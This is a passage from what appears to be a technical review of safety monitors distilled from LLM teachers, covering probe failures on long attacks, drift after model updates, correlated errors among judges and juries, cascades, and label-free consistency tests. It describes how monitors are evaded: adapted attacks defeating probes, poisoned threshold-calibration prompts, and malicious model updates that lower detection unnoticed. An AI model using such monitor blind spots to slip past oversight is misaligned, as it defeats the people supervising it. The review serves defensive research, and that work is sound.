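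These probes learned from expert and synthetic labels, not from a teacher's verdicts, so they did not inherit this failure from a teacher. The failure shows the limits of reading an input with little compute, and a distilled probe of the same design would have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so cheaper language models can have this problem too.

Tests on short prompts gave little warning that the attention probe would fail on long attacks. The probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6%, but on long attacks the probe missed 87.9% and Flash missed 6.1%. If Flash had been the probe's teacher, the two would have disagreed on at least 81.8% of the long attacks, so any comparison that included such attacks would have made the problem obvious.

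### Students that became less safe

Distillation can also damage abilities that the student already had. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small chat models safer by training them on a larger model's refusals. These students answer users rather than classify content, so the study is only indirect evidence about monitors.

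The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, responded to about 28,000 prompts from a safety benchmark in ten languages. The team fine-tuned the students on these responses and tested them on 3,150 prompts from a different benchmark, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all refusals | After training on simple refusals only |
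|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase for Llama could have been due to chance, but the increases for Qwen and Gemma persisted across repeated training runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the teacher's "boundary" refusals, which are careful responses that discuss a sensitive subject while staying harmless. A language model classified about a third of the refusals this way. When the team trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's loss of safety shrank by more than half.

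That suggests the form of the training text mattered more than the teacher's own lapses. But fine-tuning may also have overwritten some of the students' earlier training, since all three got worse at school mathematics. Most of Qwen's Swahili answers were irrelevant or unreadable before fine-tuning, whereas afterwards more of them made sense and more were unsafe.

A monitor that outputs only a verdict has no long refusals to imitate, and a probe trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to lose. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune a small language model into a monitor. They can check for it by giving the original small model the policy and testing it on the same cases as the distilled version.

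### Failures that appear after launch

A monitor can also stop working without being modified, because the traffic it checks can change. Attackers may find a new way to disguise their attacks, or the company may offer its product in another language. Gemini's attention probe would have stopped working if users had been allowed to send much longer prompts.

When a policy changes, a developer can give an LLM teacher the new wording the same day, but the student keeps applying what it learned from the old labels until someone relabels the data and retrains it. Comparing the student's verdicts with the updated teacher's shows how many the change affects.

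Replacing the teacher with a newer version can also lower agreement without the student getting worse. The new teacher may be correcting the old one's mistakes or making new ones. Running both versions on the same exchanges shows how much of the drop comes from the switch, but deciding which version is right requires labels from another source.

Probes face an additional risk because they depend on the activations of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and then ran the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. Duan scored each of the 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Duan counted an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

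Quantizing the model caused large drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method, and no failures. Fine-tuning it caused large drops in 43% to 54% of cases and failures in 13.75%. The rate of large drops also varied by subject. Across all updates, it was 57.1% for probes for private information, 35.9% for probes for harmful requests, and 7.9% for a probe that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones resembling them.

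The information had usually survived in a different form, since probes retrained on the new activations regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan therefore tried a repair that needs no labels. Run the same prompts $x$ through the old and new models to get activations $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$, then fit a map $A$ such that

$$A\,\phi'(x)\approx\phi(x).$$

The old probe can then take $A\phi'(x)$ as input. This met the study's standard for a repair in all 111 cases that needed one. The standard was lenient because it required recovering only half of the loss, but the probes for harmful requests and private information recovered almost completely.

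Some updates damage probes much less. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that detected a text's authorship lost little accuracy when moved between a base model and its post-trained version, as long as they read activations at the text itself. The information was often harder to read at the final position, where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

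A probe can also keep ranking cases correctly while its threshold stops working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and measured the rate again after 16 public model updates. In 10 of their 18 main comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

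A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC don't change.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. Realigning the activations often failed to do this, and with one kind of map the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case tested. A developer should therefore check the threshold after an update, even if realignment has restored the ranking.

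The stored prompts need protection too. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high and then reset the threshold, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Repeating the comparison on live traffic

Comparing the student with its teacher can catch all of these failures if the teacher still works. A teacher that reads text doesn't depend on the guarded model's activations, so an update to that model can break the probe without changing the teacher's verdict on a given exchange. To detect this kind of failure, the developer only needs to run a fixed set of prompts through the updated model and check whether the probe still matches the teacher.

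However, a fixed set can't show that the traffic has changed, so the developer needs a fresh sample from the deployed system. Setting thresholds requires one too. Shire and Kim describe related work in which resetting a threshold restored the false positive rate only if the prompts came from the population used to validate it.

The sample has to include exchanges that the student passed. A cascade doesn't normally send those to the teacher, so the developer has to send a random selection of them as well.

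How large should that sample be? If a failure affects a share $q$ of exchanges, the chance that $n$ random exchanges include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn},$$

which is about 5% when $n=3/q$. A failure that affects one exchange in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 checks to find with 95% confidence. For a company with 30 million exchanges a day, that is 1% of one day's traffic, and it costs about 1% as much as running the teacher on everything.

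Even a large sample can hide a failure if the developer looks only at the total. Suppose 2% of the teacher's flags are on very long prompts, and the student repeats 12% of those flags and 92% of the others. Its recall against the teacher is

$$0.98\times 0.92+0.02\times 0.12\approx 0.904.$$

The student now misses almost nine in ten of the long prompts that its teacher flags. If it had once repeated 92% of the flags on long prompts too, the total would have fallen by only 1.6 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Separate figures for each language, prompt length and kind of harm would expose the problem. Rare groups need extra sampling, because a random sample may contain only a handful of the teacher's flags in each.

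The kind of harm also matters. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and targeted one of three kinds of harm at a time. For one kind, the attacker reduced detection in three of five attempts, while neither the AUC check nor an estimate of the false positive rate showed a problem. A check on labelled harmful prompts of all three kinds detected the damage.

Duan recommends rechecking a probe after any fine-tuning of the guarded model. Traffic can change at any time, so the developer also needs regular checks between updates.

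Each of these comparisons is only as good as the teacher is on the group being compared. Comparing the attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash would have exposed the probe's failure on long attacks. But Flash Lite missed 55.4% of those attacks and the probe missed 87.9%, so at least 43% of them must have gotten past both. With Flash Lite as the teacher, those shared misses would have counted as agreement.

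## Would a second model catch what the teacher and student both miss?

A second model that took no part in training the monitor might flag harmful exchanges that the teacher and student both passed, and it costs far less than human reviewers. A developer could use it to audit stored traffic or run it alongside the monitor. It helps only where it is right and the first two are wrong, but models often make mistakes on the same cases, even when different companies built them.

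### How many mistakes two models share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to work out how often two models make the same mistake. In their study the mistake is accepting a false claim. For monitors, the equivalent is passing a harmful exchange. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two models' miss rates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Then

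$$\text{joint error}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The total can't exceed $\min(p_1,p_2)$, because two models can't jointly miss more than the better one misses. If the miss rates are 10% and 5%, independent models jointly miss 0.5% of harmful cases. At worst they jointly miss 5%, ten times as many, and adding the weaker model to the better one catches no additional harmful cases.

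In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the teacher and the original student both missed 300 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The student had missed everything that the teacher missed, so their overlap was already at its upper limit. Suppose the developer adds a third model. The formula gives the number of harmful exchanges that would still get past all three:

| Third model's miss rate | Correlation with the existing shared misses | Missed by all three |
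|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 108 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 126 |
| 15% | 0.36 | 104 |
| 20% | 0.76 (the maximum) | 200 |

If the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, the third model would catch 18 more of the exchanges that the teacher and student both miss. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but the third model's miss rate fell from 20% to 15%, it would catch 22 more. A developer choosing an outside model therefore has to consider its accuracy as well as its independence.

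### Do models from different families make different mistakes?

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five public datasets, on subjects ranging from simple facts and common misconceptions to film reviews. The team recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained probes to classify claims as true or false from the model's activations. One type, the mass-mean probe, scores a claim by where its activations fall along the line between the average for true claims and the average for false ones.

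With these probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for cross-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%). With probes fitted by logistic regression, cross-family pairs again had a lower error correlation (0.35 versus 0.42), but they both accepted slightly more false claims (8.9% versus 8.4%).

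Differences in accuracy explain part of this. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out still gave a reduction of at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who built the models.

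Error rates in the study were around 20%, high enough for chance overlap to account for about half of the joint error. Correlation matters more when both models are accurate. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses from 2.9% to 2.2%, or by nearly a quarter. Choosing a model from another family may therefore help accurate monitors more than this study suggests, provided the correlation falls by as much for them.

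Reading activations instead of answers made a larger difference. When the team matched the two methods on how often they called a claim true, joint error was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy, which cut the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had the advantage of training on correct labels, while the models answered without any training on the task. Even with probes, disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

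In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the team knew of no public connection between them.

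This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors, because two wrong yes-or-no verdicts on the same input always match. But it suggests a tradeoff in which a more capable outside model will miss less, but its remaining misses may be more like the teacher's.

### What a jury adds

If one outside model isn't enough, a developer could use several and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a jury of nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority vote of 100 people supplied the right answer for each item. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the jury was worth with a formula from survey statistics,

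$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The jury was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and neither did using only one judge from each family, which lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93.

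When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the judges would probably do better on clearer questions. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic diagnosed why school students had made mistakes in mathematics. The models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human reference at only 0.524 to 0.597. A majority vote of the models scored 0.568 against the same reference. The models all tended to see a gap in the student's understanding. In one transcript the student's answer broke off partway,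 so the human reviewers gave no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

The study covers only 100 items, and the team picked many of them because they were hard. The two human reviewers' agreement was only 0.588 before they discussed their differences, so some of the models' apparent errors are debatable. Still, the agreement between models alone would have made the diagnoses seem much more reliable than they were.

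Safety researchers sometimes rely on agreement between models. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) uses a majority vote of three safety classifiers to decide whether answers are harmful, and validates the vote by its 94% agreement with GPT-5.3. This is good evidence that the three classifiers can replace GPT-5.3, but weak evidence that any of the four models judges harm correctly.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which examines 67 models, points out that a jury also fails on any question that all its models get wrong, however it chooses among their answers. On open-ended mathematics and coding problems, correlations between pairs of models understated the rate of such questions by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On some multiple-choice tests the rate was close to zero, so this limit depends heavily on the task.

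A jury of monitors catches the most harm when it flags every exchange that any member flags. It still misses harmful exchanges that every member passes, and the members' false alarms add up. If nine monitors each flagged 1% of harmless exchanges independently, the jury would flag 8.6% of them.

### Some cases are hard for every model

Two models can make the same mistakes without shared training because some cases are harder than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around a small open chatbot, including a guard model that classifies text, two probes and two text filters. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The guard model blocked nearly everything. Among the other six safeguards, the correlation between pairs in which requests succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

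Much of the association between safeguards may reflect how easily each request succeeds against the unprotected chatbot, rather than a shared weakness. Allowing for this removed 71% of the association. When the same attack was run repeatedly with no safeguard in place, the results of different runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that.

Kohli, by contrast, found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the jury's shortfall on the main dataset. Kohli defined difficulty by disagreement among people, while Alotaibi and Ahmed defined it by the attack's success against the chatbot. A case can be easy for people but hard for most models. A monitor's developer should worry most about those cases, because a human reviewer would catch them and another model might not.

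Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted the attack to each safeguard, so their correlations show whether the same requests get through different safeguards, not whether the same wording would fool two at once. They also attacked the assembled system. Estimates based on testing the safeguards one at a time overstated how many attacks the system would stop and put its false refusal rate at 60%, when the measured rate was 83%.

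### A cheap judge backed by an expensive one

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested cheap judges backed up by large models, although the task was to grade quality rather than detect harm. The cheap judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost between 16 and 357 times as much to run. All five graded samples from nine human-labelled panels of work such as learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions.

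On seven of the panels, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the 12 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

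Not all of these were clear-cut errors. In panels with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would make every model depart from the human labels in the same way.

They then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades, in which the decision model handles the cases it is confident about and an LLM judge handles the rest. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Cascades starting with the Decider beat it by at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was already the best judge on most panels. Juries did no better. The cascades did save money. In the main test, a cascade that matched the best LLM judge cost less than half as much on most panels.

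These results are not evidence about distillation. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data, so nobody outside the company knows whether Jev is a student of another model. The Decider is fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and about 85% of its 626,033 training examples come from the tasksource collection. Its training code also labels synthetic examples with GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the LLM judges, so the Decider may be partly a student of that model. Perplexity doesn't say how many examples were labeled this way. A monitor trained directly on an LLM judge's verdicts would probably share at least as many of that judge's mistakes.

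### Where a second model did help

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the best evidence for combining monitors. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two language models fine-tuned as classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. The two language models ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than the probe and the larger model did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger model let fewer attacks through than using either alone. It also did better than averaging the scores of the two language models, which takes more compute.

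The team chose the weights for each average on the test set, which inflates the score of every combination. But equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result. The rank correlation also covers all the attempts, including those that both monitors catch easily, so the drop in successful attacks is more direct evidence that the monitors missed different attacks.

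*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes and language models complement each other. Its monitors screened for conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Averaging a probe's score with a language model's usually worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. The exception was the strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, where adding a probe saved money but did not improve on the model's best performance.

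### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers determined the right answer. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, GPT-4o generated the training data and labelled both the training and the test sets. If a probe and a language model each reproduce GPT-4o's labels with a few unrelated errors, averaging their scores cancels some of those errors and brings the result closer to GPT-4o's labels, including the wrong ones. The measured gain can therefore come entirely from removing errors that GPT-4o didn't make. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", though they report that people largely agreed with its labels.

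The result from *Constitutional Classifiers++* is harder to explain this way, because the rubric used to grade the answers didn't come from the monitors' training labels.

Whether the models read activations or text may matter as much. Cunningham and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues paired a probe, which reads activations, with a model that reads text. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes and text answers with text answers. The findings can both be true if two probes share as many mistakes as two text readers do, but a probe and a text reader share fewer. Alfano and colleagues note that probes used alone are less accurate than language-model classifiers, so developers often pair the two.

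This kind of diversity may not protect against a determined attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe on the chatbot's middle layer blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of those that an automated attack had adapted to it. The guard model, which reads the text, still blocked 96% of the adapted requests it faced, but a different attack got past it more often.

The tasks also differ. Kohli, Cohn and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch all used questions on which people often disagree, and models may interpret such questions alike. They also tested whether a combination beats its *best* member, which is a demanding standard. McKenzie and colleagues' results are less of an exception by that standard, because combining monitors did not improve on their strongest one.

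None of these experiments measured how often an outside model catches what a distilled monitor and its teacher both miss. The evidence suggests choosing an outside model that is accurate, reads a different kind of input and was trained on different labels. Relative to its teacher, a probe trained on the teacher's verdicts meets only the second condition, a different kind of input. A language model from another company may have been trained on different labels and still make similar mistakes.

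### What a cascade cannot recover

Even a model that would recognise a shared miss can't help if it never receives the exchange. In a cascade, let $e$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first monitor escalates, and let $r$ be the second model's recall on those. If the system passes everything else, its recall is

$$e\,r\le e.$$

Of the million exchanges, the original student flagged 550 harmless ones and 630 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A perfect second model that received only the flagged exchanges would remove all 550 false alarms, but it wouldn't catch any of the 370 harmful exchanges the student missed.

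In their 2025 study of classifiers that need less compute, Cunningham and colleagues found that a two-stage system could slightly outperform its strongest classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, because the weaker first stage screened out many exchanges that the stronger model would have flagged by mistake. The gain therefore came from fewer false alarms rather than fewer misses. They also warn that attackers might learn to get past the first stage reliably.

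A developer can raise $e$ by escalating more exchanges. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* escalates about a hundred times as many exchanges as it eventually flags, which gives the second model a chance to catch harmful exchanges to which the probe gives only slightly suspicious scores. McKenzie and colleagues escalate the cases with scores closest to the median, where their probe's predictions are least certain. That rule suits their test sets, where half the cases are high-stakes. In live traffic, harm is rare and the median exchange is harmless, so a developer would need a different cutoff.

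Neither approach picks up a case that the teacher and student both confidently miss. On the kinds of input the teacher misses, the student's score is near zero, well below any practical threshold for suspicion or doubt. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern where there was no known teacher. The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade never passes those verdicts to another model.

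To reach such cases, the developer has to send the outside model some exchanges that the monitor confidently passed. Suppose the outside model would catch half of the 300 shared misses and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 from the million exchanges would contain about three shared misses. The outside model would flag one or two of them along with about ten harmless exchanges, and someone would still have to review the flagged exchanges to find the real misses.

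## Can shared mistakes be found without human labels?

A developer can prove that two models share some mistakes without labelling any cases, but can't learn how many they share in total. The proof relies on contradictions within each model's outputs, so it can't detect mistakes that the models make consistently. This is a serious limit for distilled monitors, because a student learns its teacher's consistent mistakes most reliably.

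### Counting contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues developed the method, which they call the consistency floor, for factual claims. It has three steps:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might put 61 below 72, and its opposite would put 61 above 72.
2. Ask both models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs on which both models accept both claims.

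A model that accepts both claims must have accepted a false one. So on every pair counted in step 3, the two models accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

Suppose the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The developer can count these 6 pairs without labels, and so knows that the shared error rate is at least 6%. On the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. When both models reject it, their answers look exactly like two correct answers.

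There is also an upper bound, because the models can share an error only on a pair where they both accept the same claim:

$$\text{both accept both claims}\;\le\;\text{shared error}\;\le\;\text{both accept a common claim}.$$

If the models accept a common claim on 90 of the 100 pairs, their shared error rate could be anything from 6% to 90%. On 84 of those pairs, they jointly accept just one claim, which could be true or false without changing any verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts can't narrow the range without further assumptions. In their experiments with probes, the median upper bound was between 56% and 99%, depending on the dataset and type of probe, while the median shared error rate was at most 15%.

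The lower bound gets weaker when training makes the models more consistent. For probes on BoolQ, the table gives the share of joint errors that contradictions proved, and the share that stayed hidden because both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the remaining cases of joint error, only one probe contradicted itself.

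| Type of probe | Training data | Proved | Hidden in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | One claim from each pair | 20% | 50% |
| Mass-mean | Both claims | 5% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | One claim from each pair | 62% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | Both claims | 37% | 25% |

Training on both claims also lowered the proved share on the other three datasets, with one small exception. A low count can therefore mean that two models share few mistakes or that they make them consistently. A high count can also be misleading. Contradictions proved 71% to 98% of the joint errors in the models' text answers, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After the team adjusted the thresholds to remove that tendency, the range fell to 30% to 78%.

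### Ranking the cases where both models agree

The count doesn't show which of the other agreements are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the models' activations to separate shared errors from correct agreements. Its AUROC (another name for AUC) is the chance that it ranks a shared error above a correct agreement, so guessing scores 0.5. With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on. On unseen datasets, it averaged 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the type of probe.

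On simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of the detector's list found 78% of the shared errors among the claims both probes accepted. A detector trained on other datasets found 38%. Some transferred detectors did worse than guessing, so a developer can't assume that a detector trained on known attacks will help with new attacks.

The detector also needs labelled examples of shared errors. A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranks the cases where the probes agree by the confidence of the less confident probe, lowest first, and reached 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. But it would probably work badly on a teacher's blind spot, where the student has learned to pass harmful requests with high confidence, because those requests would be at the bottom of the list.

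Using both models' activations didn't help either. A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better, and a logistic probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better still, at 0.90. So the best way to find the mistakes shared by two weak classifiers was to use a stronger classifier, which requires correct labels to train.

### From false claims to harmful requests

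These experiments used claims about facts, film reviews and short passages. No published study appears to have measured the consistency floor for safety monitors, and it can't be applied to them directly because a request has no natural opposite. A developer could pair a harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one, but knowing that exactly one is harmful usually means knowing which one, which is already a label. A developer could also ask an LLM judge separately whether a request breaks the policy and whether it complies, and check whether the answers contradict each other. This check doesn't work for a probe, because it gives only one score.

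A more practical approach is to change a request without changing whether it is harmful, for example by translating it, rewording it or adding irrelevant text. If a monitor passes one version and flags the other, one of its verdicts must be wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules for such tests from earlier research, including several for content moderation, such as replacing words with others that sound the same.

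The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the mistakes that a teacher and student share. If both pass version A of a request and both flag version B, they are both wrong about A if the request is harmful and both wrong about B if it is harmless. If both flag the same seven of ten versions and pass the other three, they share at least three mistakes. The bound is the smaller of the number of versions both flag and the number both pass. If both pass all ten versions of a harmful request, they share ten mistakes, but the bound is zero.

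The test is more useful when it starts from a request known to be harmful. If the changes preserve the harm, every version that neither model flags is a shared miss, so one label can cover many versions.

Whether the test exposes a shared mistake also depends on how the developer changes the input. If the teacher fails to flag orders to destroy data when they are phrased as routine maintenance, translating such an order into German will probably keep that phrasing, and both models may miss it again. The developer has to remove the maintenance phrasing to expose the mistake, which requires some idea of what causes it.

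### Tests on real monitors

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* comes closest to a controlled version of this test. It translates only the user's request and keeps the agent's actions, the surrounding text and the human-readable record of each step the same. The dataset also has labels, so we can compare how often a monitor's verdict changed with how often it was wrong.

| Monitor | Most verdicts changed by any translation | Unsafe steps missed in English | Safe steps blocked in English |
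|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 3.9% | 46.0% | 17.2% |
| TS-Guard | 9.3% | 10.8% | 7.1% |

Nemotron Nano 9B missed almost half of the unsafe steps but rarely changed its verdict. TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions, changed its verdict more than twice as often but was far more accurate. Ranking these monitors by consistency would put some in the wrong order.

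Gemini was perfectly consistent, apparently because it judged the agent's actions without using the user's request. When the team removed the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. A monitor can therefore pass this kind of test by ignoring whatever the tester changes.

Some changed verdicts are unrelated to language. Adding a space at the end of the request and removing double spaces changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Each change still proves that one of the two verdicts was wrong, but the cause is random variation. A developer looking for weaknesses in particular languages should subtract this background rate, as the study did. After that correction, rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model.

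Rewording the text a monitor judges can have a larger effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open monitors on paraphrased chatbot answers. One monitor gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Depending on the monitor, 36% to 75% of the answers it confidently called unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it called safe. Some of these percentages are round numbers, which suggests that few answers were in this group. For every monitor, fewer than 1% of the answers it confidently called safe had a paraphrase that it called unsafe.

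When the monitors were trained to give every paraphrase of an answer the average score, the share of borderline answers whose verdict changed with the wording fell from about 59% to 3% in the three smaller monitors. But the monitors became more consistent partly by calling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy against human labels fell by about 1%. Training them toward a more cautious score reduced the inconsistency less but raised accuracy by about 2%. A monitor trained to pass a consistency test therefore needs a separate test of its accuracy.

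Adding harmless context can also change verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five monitors on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages. The monitors changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. About 72% of the changes turned a correct flag into a miss, and the rest turned a miss into a correct flag.

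These studies report each monitor's changes separately, not how often two monitors changed the same verdicts. All 489,000 verdicts from the translation study are public, so other researchers could calculate this for many pairs of monitors, but none of those pairs is known to be a teacher and its student.

### When a change alters the meaning

All of this assumes that the change doesn't affect whether the request is harmful. If a translation turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a monitor that flags the first and passes the second has made no mistake. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were for chatbots to refuse in other languages. But severe mistranslations accounted for some of the most extreme cases, which a search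 for changed verdicts will tend to pick out.

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and found apparent failures in 18% of the tests on average. They checked 937 of these failures by hand, and a sizeable share were false alarms. So someone still has to read at least a sample of the changed verdicts before treating their number as a lower bound.

Developers can also test whether a verdict changes when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compared LLM judges' stability under superficial edits with their responsiveness to edits that altered what a claim asserted. The judges scored 0.945 on stability and only 0.319 on responsiveness. An equivalent test for a safety monitor would replace an authorised test target with a stranger's computer and check whether the verdict changes from pass to flag. This would expose a monitor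 that ignores the request, but someone has to decide the right verdict for each version.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

Other methods try to estimate each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979. Medical researchers use similar methods, called latent class models, when no perfect test for a disease exists. The latent class is the unobserved truth, which here is whether an exchange is harmful.

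The basic version assumes that the models err independently once the truth is fixed. Let $t_i$ be 1 if model $i$ flags an exchange and 0 if it passes it, let $r_i$ and $f_i$ be its recall and false positive rate, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. The probability of a pattern of verdicts from $n$ models is then

$$\pi\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i^{t_i}(1-r_i)^{1-t_i}+(1-\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{t_i}(1-f_i)^{1-t_i}.$$

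The method looks for the values that best explain how often each pattern occurs. Three models can produce eight patterns, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate, three recalls and three false positive rates.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 exchanges, half of them harmful. The teacher catches 700 of the 1,000 harmful ones, and the student gives the same verdict as the teacher on every exchange. An outside model catches 80% of the harmful exchanges the teacher caught and 80% of those it missed. None of the three models flags a harmless exchange.

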